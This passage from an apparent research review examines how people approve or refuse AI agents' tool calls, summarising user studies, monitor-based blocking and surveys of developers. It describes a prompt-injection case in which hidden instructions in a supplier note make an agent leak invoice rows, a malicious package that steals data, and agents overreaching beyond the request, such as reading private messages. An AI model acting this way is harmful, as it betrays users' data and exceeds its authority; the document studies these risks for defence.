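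Phone users could also rely on each other. In the 2012 interviews, six of the 25 people had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles, and Felt and colleagues hoped that a knowledgeable minority could warn everyone else. That can work for an app or a shared tool with thousands of users, but not for a command that one agent writes once.

Agents also choose many of their actions themselves, whereas a phone app often asks for permission just after the user has tapped something. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) finds that established principles of access control still hold for agents, but that this autonomy changes how control works. It also notes that agents receive instructions in ordinary language, which phone permission systems never had and which often reveal what the agent may do. An approval prompt could show the relevant instruction beside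 the proposed call, so the user can compare them without having to remember what they asked for.

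## Experiments on whether people grant approvals correctly

To measure how well people review an agent's calls, researchers can plant harmful ones and count how many people refuse them.

Researchers first have to decide which tool calls people ought to refuse, and reviewers often disagree about that. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the two main experiments, Anthropic planted commands it considered clearly dangerous, while Yan counted any action outside the user's request as overreach, even one as mild as phoning the airport.

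### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

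The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
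| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rarely caught commands that auto mode missed. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because the same commands looked harmless to both. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

The 89% is less certain than the large sample suggests, because Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were nine, each shown equally often, a reviewer that always missed one of them would score 89%. Anthropic also doesn't report a false-positive rate for the reviewer or the testers. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught about as many dangerous commands as these testers did.

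People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. If the testers refused ordinary prompts about 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do, they were by that point barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show it, and testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The phone experiment by Vance and colleagues is better evidence that attention fades, because it followed the same students for three weeks.

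Fatigue also seems to be the smaller part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had much time to tire. Fewer prompts might recover some of the 12 points that people lost later.

The artificial setting may partly explain this result. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a test environment was destroyed. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and a command planted in unrelated work should be easier to notice than overreach that grows out of the task. The study doesn't show which of these opposing biases was larger. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands a developer would catch on a company's live server, but better evidence that people shown an approval prompt don't always read it.

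The result also favours the product that Anthropic sells. Anthropic's post doesn't list the commands or reproduce the prompts, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The post also describes the participants inconsistently, as testers in the text and as developers in the chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes.

Willison accepts the main finding and thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation, particularly of the claims about prompt injection. He gives the example of a malicious package with instructions to fetch model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them steals the user's data, and he doubts any version of auto mode could prevent this. A person reading the approval prompt would have the same difficulty.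 Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

On the forum Lemmy, eicker objected that failing to spot malicious prompts is no reason to remove people from the decision. The objection has some merit, because every tester had the same experience, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better with a different kind of prompt.

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand may be sound despite a 13.6% catch rate. A developer reviewing one change to a live database has more time and more to lose than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session.

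### Deciding in advance

If people answer prompts badly, they might do better by setting rules before the agent starts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Of the 121 people who finished the study, 113 remained after preregistered exclusions.

They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox in the morning to wrapping up travel plans in the evening. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. Seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants read descriptions in plain language, and each person used one of three designs:

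- In the approve-everything design, the participant allowed or denied every action.
- With model review, a language model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant.
- With standing rules, the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting and private information.

| | Approve everything | Model review | Standing rules |
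|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions and the order they appeared in, Yan estimates that people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with model review (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference isn't statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs, so participants weren't refusing everything.

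Participants saw about seven fewer prompts each with the rules than when approving every action individually. Most of this reduction came from five of the 18 actions, such as searching the inbox, which fell outside the four categories and always ran. Participants' own rules removed only about two more prompts per person. This suggests that a harness may avoid more prompts by deciding which calls never need a rule than by letting users write rules for the others.

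After adjustment, total time was 12.9 seconds shorter with rules than with approving everything, but the interval runs from 46.3 seconds shorter to 20.6 seconds longer. Yan's figures imply that people spent about 31 seconds setting the rules, which they would need to do only once, so the rules might save about 45 seconds on a second, similar day.

### Why the rules stopped so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The table tracks the 245 overreach actions the group encountered.

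| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, people approved 133 at a prompt and the rules allowed the other 15 automatically. Most rules left the decision to a person, who usually approved the action.

This doesn't explain everything, because people who were asked about every action saw the same descriptions and approved overreach only 40% of the time, compared with 67% at the prompts that "ask" rules produced. Some of that gap exists because people who had chosen "never" didn't get a prompt, which leaves the most cautious decisions out of the 67%. But even if those automatic blocks count as refusals, 60% of the overreach ran under the rules. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk,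 but Yan didn't collect their reasons, so this is a guess.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. Choosing "never" for all four categories would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also six of the 11 necessary ones, including the ride to the airport. The exception was private information, where both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked no necessary actions. Participants had no way to know which actions would come up, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for this category.

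Some approvals were arguably reasonable too. The table gives the share of people who said yes when they saw each overreach action.

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Model review | "Ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
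| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Many people would be happy for an assistant to call the airport, so approving that call is a mistake only by the standard of the assigned task. Approving a request to read private messages is harder to excuse. Before the simulated day, Yan had also asked participants about similar actions. In the rules group, 56 of the later prompts concerned a kind of action that the person had said an assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, but approval prompts are weak protection if people so easily approve what they had earlier ruled out.

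Participants still reported high control under all three designs. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly reports, from a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, that lapses in oversight often happened without the user noticing. A harness developer therefore can't judge a permission system by asking users whether they feel in control.

Yan added participants to the rules group after the original recruitment left it smaller than the others. Assignment was then no longer random, so Yan repeated the analysis on the original sample. That sample had 34 people approving everything, 44 with model review and 16 with rules. The gap was slightly larger in this analysis. People with rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved everything (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than people with model review (4.4 to 33.5).

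That check is reassuring, but the original groups had 34, 44 and 16 people, a split that would be unusual if each person had an equal chance of joining each group. Perhaps more people quit when they reached the extra step of setting rules, in which case those who stayed may not have been typical.

### Blocking a call or asking about it

The model in Yan's experiment sent ten of the 18 actions to participants for approval, including all seven overreach actions. Participants approved 46% of the overreach, so the 53.9% blocking rate measures their judgement, not the model's. They knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, but this doesn't seem to have made them more suspicious.

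If the harness had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions: booking the ride, moving a promotional email to the trash and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Anthropic's auto mode works more like this, since it doesn't normally prompt the user after blocking an action. If the harness had instead asked the testers about auto mode's 937 blocks, and they had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 800 of the dangerous commands.

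How the harness handles a suspicious call can therefore matter as much as how accurately it detects one. Asking a person makes sense when they know something the model doesn't, such as whether they want the ride. It helps much less when the person is likely to approve any request.

Predicting people's answers doesn't solve this, because a model that learns from their mistakes will repeat them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 205 people decided what data an assistant could share in imagined situations. Their choices were consistent enough within a given context for a model to predict them with 85.1% accuracy, but many participants gave too much or too little permission. A model trained on the answers in Yan's rules group would learn to approve most overreach.

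### Why people caught 60% in one study and 14% in the other

People who were asked to approve every action in Yan's experiment caught more than four times the share of problems that Anthropic's testers did, but the two studies differed in almost every way that could affect participants' attention.

| | Anthropic | Yan, approve everything |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to refuse | One per session | 7 of 18 |
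| Length | More than 50 prompts in some sessions | 18 prompts |
| Participant's job | Coding work | Deciding what the assistant may do |
| What the prompt described | A command | An everyday action in plain language |
| Preparation | Didn't know what the study measured | Eight questions about what an assistant may do |
| Reason to refuse | Clearly dangerous | Outside the request |
| Caught | 13.6% | 59.6% |

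The rarity of bad requests is probably one of the main reasons. Someone who sees a questionable request every two or three prompts has good reason to keep reading, but a tester who has approved 30 harmless commands has learned that reading them changes nothing. Using a real agent is much closer to the second situation.

The opening questions also gave Yan's participants a great deal of preparation. Five of the eight described an assistant doing something the user hadn't asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old record. Almost the same actions then appeared in the simulated day. This overlap was useful for comparing people's preferences with their decisions, but participants also learned what to look out for.

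Session length can't explain much of the difference, since testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. The seriousness of the requests can't explain much of it either, because a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to refuse than travel insurance. The wording may matter a good deal, since almost anyone can understand "read your private messages", while a shell command takes some knowledge and effort to interpret.

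Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The higher rate shows how well people can do when requests are short and readable and reviewing them is their only task. The lower rate comes from conditions closer to ordinary coding, but it may underestimate people's performance because the testers had nothing at stake.

### Changing what the prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the prompt itself. It focused on calls that look harmless without their history. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are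 all fine, but the file contains the invoice details the user wanted to withhold.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, divided equally among four versions of the approval prompt, each made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. The first version gave a short description of the action, and the second added the call's exact inputs. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them to show the consequence of the action, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and sending it would transfer them to the auditor.

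| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the simplest prompt to the fullest, while legitimate approvals fell by about six points, so people were getting better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones rather than just refusing more. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. The effect of stating the consequence is less certain. Doing so lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points compared with the log, but the interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point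 increase. Each version had only 20 users, and Hossain and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At these median times, 100 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with stated consequences. Participants also rated the two most detailed prompts as much more demanding. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), as summarised by Hossain and colleagues, found a similar trade-off when people supervise agents on manipulative websites. People help the agent avoid the tricks, but their attention narrows and their mental effort grows. Few developers would accept the extra time and effort for every `grep`, so detailed prompts make sense only if the harness rarely requests approval.

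The share of bad requests matters here too, because participants who expect half the requests to be malicious will study the evidence. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the dominant risk when violations are rare. Stating the consequence didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the ledger.

The consequence statement has to be correct. The ledger takes its facts from a separate monitor that records each call and tracks which files came from which, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own account. This is a wise precaution, because *Are You Sure?* (Hossain et al., 2026), an experiment with 303 people, reports that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them. But the volunteers in the ledger study saw only correct statements, so that study doesn't show whether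 they would catch a wrong one.

Hossain and colleagues also tested letting the monitor block suspicious calls without asking a person. With one agent, the share of malicious runs in which an unsafe action went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. These runs used different cases from the study with volunteers, so the 5.0% isn't directly comparable with the volunteers' 24.2%. Still, the results fit the pattern in the other experiments, where blocking a detected danger works better than asking someone about it.

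### Choosing when to ask

A harness can also change when it asks for approval. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied this for multi-step tasks, where a small early mistake can ruin everything that follows. If each step is 90% reliable, a ten-step task succeeds only about 35% of the time.

They first watched eight people use commercial agents. When something had gone wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning, found the first bad one, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model of the time each possible check would take. In simplified form:

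**Expected time = time to check + (chance the work is right × time for the remaining steps) + (chance it is wrong × time to find, fix and redo the work and finish the task)**

The model works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest total. In one example with five steps, the early steps are the least reliable. Once the first step is known to be right, the model places checks after the second, third and fifth steps. Checking every step would waste time on reliable ones, and checking only at the end would risk having to redo everything.

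Zhou and colleagues then compared these planned checks with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people each tried both arrangements while supervising a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The planned checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

Planned checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when it made it in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. People also spent 38% less time on each check, since they had only the latest steps to consider. This supports asking for approval of a plan or an early result, before the agent has built much on it.

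The experiment measured time and preference, not whether people refused dangerous actions. Its model also assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong, and it measures the loss in seconds. This is true of a shopping cart before payment, but not of a deleted database or an email to the wrong person. Planned checks could therefore reduce wasted work, but a harness would still need a separate rule for calls that nobody can undo.

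### No direct test of classes

No experiment appears to vary the number of approval classes, or to compare classes with an allow list and count the harmful calls people approve. Yan compared four rules with two designs that had no user-written rules, but the designs also differed in when people decided and which actions they saw. Yan leaves comparing broad categories with more specific rules to future work.

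The closest test of whether people grant approvals correctly is the 16-person study by Li and colleagues, in which people gave more standing permissions when they could limit what those permissions covered. Four of its six comparison tasks included an escalation. In one, the agent fixed a bug as asked, then read a secret key and changed a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. These tasks could have shown how often people catch escalations, but Li and colleagues report which permissions people chose and what they thought of the prompts, not how many escalations they refused.

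Participants' median confidence about what they had permitted was 5 out of 5 with limited permissions and 3 with ordinary ones. But Yan's participants also felt in control, so these ratings are weak evidence of safety. One of the researchers moderated every session by video call, which may have led participants to judge the new system more favorably.

The same study suggests that people can write firmer rules than "ask" when they have a particular danger in mind. For three further tasks, Li and colleagues had each participant write a prohibition or limit in ordinary language, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone else. The system turned 45 of the 48 into working rules but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Because participants had to write these limits, the study doesn't show how many would do so unprompted. In Yan's experiment, where participants chose freely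 but had only four broad categories, just 16 of 140 rules were "never".

Researchers know even less about how developers reach their decisions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found no earlier study of how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents. Anthropic recorded whether its testers approved a command, but not what they thought it would do. Some testers may have misread the command, while others may not have read it or may have understood it and not cared. Clearer class names could help only those who misread it.

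A direct test of approval classes would give several groups of people the same long series of calls from one agent. Some groups would use two, four or eight classes, and another would build an allow list as it went. Harmful calls should be rare, as they are in ordinary use, and the researchers should count prompts, harmful calls that ran and harmless calls that people refused. They should also include calls that run without a prompt, because a broad allow-list entry can let harmful calls run without anyone being asked.

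## What users say they understand and would allow

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they understand their agents and decide on permission requests. They then turned the recurring answers into a survey that 115 people completed.

The researchers recruited interviewees through their professional contacts. Half worked in Sweden, and 13 worked for companies with more than 500 employees. The researchers found survey respondents through industry contacts, social media, Reddit groups and interviewees who shared the survey. All were unpaid volunteers, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views about permissions. The survey ended early for anyone who hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, which left 107 people for the permission questions and probably removed some of the least attentive users.

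Respondents mostly ticked prewritten statements, often several at once. The percentages therefore show how many people said a statement described them, not how often they act that way.

### Understanding that comes after the call

Of the 115 survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, 24.3% said they partly did, and one person said they didn't. In the interviews, almost half described partial understanding or none. The results may differ because the two groups were different people, or because interviewers can ask follow-up questions that expose gaps a survey misses.

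Yet 62.6% of the survey respondents doubted that agents did what they said they were doing, so at least 41 people both claimed full understanding and had these doubts. A person can honestly give both answers if "understanding" means being able to follow the agent's output. One interviewee understood the results but not what happened "under the hood". Another said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

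People get much of this understanding by checking the agent's work. 73.9% of respondents review its changes by hand, and 67.0% look at its logs or reasoning. These checks help catch mistakes, but an approval prompt appears before there are any changes to review. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. A second couldn't tell what sub-agents were doing or what instructions they had, so approving the start of a sub-agent would mean approving work they couldn't follow.

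### Claimed reading and measured detection

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Some look at only part of a request, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time.

In reply to another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people claimed to pay close attention but did not claim to read carefully. Other samples give different figures. Of the 16 participants in Li and colleagues' study, only three said during screening that they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to dismiss the prompts.

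The larger gap is between how carefully people say they read and how much they catch. Paid testers caught 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If 47.7% of those testers read carefully and everyone else caught nothing, the careful readers would still have caught only 29%. Perhaps fewer people read carefully than say they do, or careful reading often isn't enough, or the testers took less care than practitioners do with their own code. The two studies can't settle this, because neither compared what people said with what the same people did.

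Older security research has made closer comparisons. *Asking for a Friend* (Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared 2,092 people's responses to real software update messages with 517,932 records of when computers installed those updates. People said they would update within a week, but most computers took a few weeks. The survey was still informative because its errors were mostly consistent. For example, people who usually updated promptly were faster in both sets of data, although the difference was larger in the survey.

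That consistency did not hold for details in the messages, such as whether the update needed a restart. Respondents may not have read the messages carefully, or may not have known what influenced them. Surveys are therefore a reasonable guide to whether people worry more about deletion than about read access, but a poor guide to how well they read a prompt.

*Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) followed 122 people for six weeks and found that their self-reports matched their behaviour for relatively few activities. These were mostly specific actions that they took regularly, unlike reading a prompt attentively.

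Technical knowledge doesn't remove the problem. In *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022), 55 IT workers said that a website's expired security certificate affected their trust in the site, but only 36 of them had inspected the certificate. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study developers reviewing code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. Salerno and colleagues report that developers looked at the labelled code for longer but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

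People also tend to give answers that make them look good. *I never reuse passwords!* (Abels, Smith and Ortloff, 2025) presents a 13-question scale for measuring this tendency in security surveys. The scale was validated only for people without a computing background, so researchers can't simply use it to correct a survey of developers. Still, because of this tendency, the 20.6% who admit to approving by default are probably a minimum, and the 47.7% who claim to read carefully are probably a maximum.

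### Where users' limits match the four classes

The survey's answers about which kinds of access worry people are more reliable. The table lists them next to the four approval classes.

| Class | What practitioners said | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 98.1% were more willing to grant it than other access | Well, except for sensitive data |
| Mutating | 69.2% were less willing to allow deletion, and 23.4% would never allow it | Partly, because users treat deletion as a separate risk |
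| Exec-capable | 56.1% would never grant administrator rights | Poorly, because users single out privileged commands |
| Control-plane | One interviewee refused any change to settings | Unknown, because the survey results include no figure for it |

In addition, 76.6% said they check requests more carefully if they involve writing, deleting or raising the agent's privileges. That answer covers mutating calls and some exec-capable ones, so it supports separating read-only calls from all others more than it supports having four classes.

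On many systems, a developer gives a command administrator rights by putting `sudo` before it. A harness would class both a `sudo` command and `npm test` as exec-capable, but many developers would refuse the first and approve the second. Refusing `sudo` protects the operating system, but a script can delete all of a developer's own documents without administrator rights.

Interviewees were also wary of unfamiliar commands, package installation and wildcards, which let one command act on many files. A person can see all of these in a prompt. The ability to run arbitrary code is harder to see, which is a good reason for the harness to identify exec-capable calls itself.

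Control-plane calls are the least clear. Administrator rights, perhaps the nearest equivalent, concern the computer rather than the agent's own sessions and permissions. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. Salerno and colleagues report no figures on sub-agents, scheduled jobs or edits to an allow list, so users may not think of these as one category.

### Limits that cut across the classes

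Some of the respondents' firmest limits depend on the data rather than the operation. Of the 107 respondents, 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information. At least 64 must have been more willing to grant read-only access but unwilling ever to grant access to sensitive data. A read-only rule can't satisfy both preferences, so the harness needs a separate rule for sensitive files.

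Respondents were also less willing to grant a request that didn't match what they had asked for (67.3%). One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others as well. Another found that the agent had created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. All of these changes would still belong in the mutating class.

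Users also judge an action by whether they can undo it. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, and Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state whether an action is reversible and how to recover. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students who used a general-purpose agent wanted approval for actions that were both irreversible and visible to other people. High impact alone did not create the same demand. Ajar's scoring gives similar actions the greatest weight. Fifteen of the students wanted better previews, which make sense for an email or a public post because the user can inspect it before it goes out.

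Finally, 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Approval classes can handle these differences fairly easily, because a harness can keep the same labels and use looser rules inside a sandbox.

A refusal can be as hard to interpret as an approval. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues distinguish refusing access to a password file from forbidding any action that needs the password. A plain "no" usually covers only the first, so the agent may legitimately try another approach, even one the user would also have refused.

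Among respondents, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. But 42.1% said they sometimes skip reading the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Such a record would help someone investigate a mistake, but it probably wouldn't make many people supervise the agent more closely while it works.

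### Sharing data with an imagined assistant

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, published in November 2025, asked people about specific requests rather than the general limits that Salerno and colleagues' respondents gave. The researchers recruited 205 US adults online, excluded two for invalid answers, and had the rest imagine training a personal assistant.

Each person answered 20 permission questions on matters such as travel, health and finance. They could choose to always share a piece of data, share it just this time, withhold it just this time, or never share it. In five questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need. The researchers warned participants that this could happen and asked about their privacy concerns beforehand, which should have made them more careful, but nobody risked any real data.

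About 97% of participants shared at least one item the task didn't need, and 91% withheld at least one it did need. When people thought an unnecessary item was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they recognised it as unnecessary, they still shared it 38% of the time. Better understanding would therefore have prevented only some of the excess sharing.

Some of this did little harm. For example, people often shared the name of an online workspace when the assistant had no use for it. They were much more careful with US Social Security numbers, which they withheld in about 46% of the cases where the task required one. They still shared the number in more than half of those cases, so people who promise in general never to share sensitive data may do so when a particular task gives them a reason.

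People were more cautious when the assistant mistakenly included unnecessary data in a question. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% on questions without unnecessary data to about 79% on questions with it. The proportion who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, although this may partly be because there were fewer questions with mistakes, so people had fewer chances to choose it. The researchers conclude that an agent's performance affects people's willingness to grant permissions. The results show more directly that people reject some bad requests, but they don't establish that one mistake makes people trust the agent less with later, legitimate requests.

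### When a correct prediction is a bad decision

The researchers then built a model to predict whether a person would share a piece of data. It used that person's earlier choices, their background and attitudes, and the choices of people with similar preferences.

| Information and decisions | Choices the model decided | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, every choice | 100% | 85.1% |
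| Full history, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |
| History from one to four requests | 100% | 77.7% |
| No history | 100% | 66.9% |

The 94.4% figure is less useful than it sounds because, out of 1,000 choices, the model would decide only 259, get about 15 wrong, and leave the other 741 to the user. The 66.9% figure is weaker still. People chose to share in 69.3% of the test cases, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right slightly more often, even though it would have shared everything people wanted to withhold.

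The test also counted only "always share" and "never share" as correct answers. In more than half of their answers, participants asked the assistant to check again next time, much as Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The accuracy figures therefore cover only firm preferences, not the cases where people wanted to keep deciding for themselves.

General attitudes are a poor substitute for a record of choices. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) combined data from the study just described and four others, covering 1,000 people. When given no earlier sharing decisions, the best language model matched 40.4% of people's answers. This figure isn't comparable with the 66.9% above, because most questions had four or five possible answers instead of two. People's stated privacy attitudes were often a worse guide to their answers than their experience with AI, so a harness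 shouldn't infer detailed permissions from a general statement such as "I care about privacy".

A model that correctly predicts what a user would allow can still share data unnecessarily. Suppose a travel tool requests a passport number for a domestic flight that doesn't require one. A user who always shares passport numbers with travel tools would probably approve the request, so an accurate model would approve it too. In other cases, such as letting a film service see someone's viewing history, the user's preference is largely enough to decide whether to share the data.

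*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) found, in 14,682 decisions about phone permissions, that following people's stated preferences made a model's decisions match theirs more often, but could also make those decisions less safe, because people tended to grant too much. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) also tries to match users' earlier decisions, by checking whether an old decision logically settles a new request. This makes the result easier to audit, but it can still extend a careless approval to new requests.

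Past approvals may not reflect what users prefer. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described clicking through familiar prompts and approving requests because they were in a hurry. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as consent to future automation.

A harness could instead share data automatically only when the model predicts that the user would approve and a separate check finds that the task needs the data. When the model predicts a refusal, the harness should ask the user rather than block the request. In the study, the model wrongly predicted refusal for 87.5% of the payment details that people were willing to share, so automatic blocking would have stopped many purchases they wanted to make.
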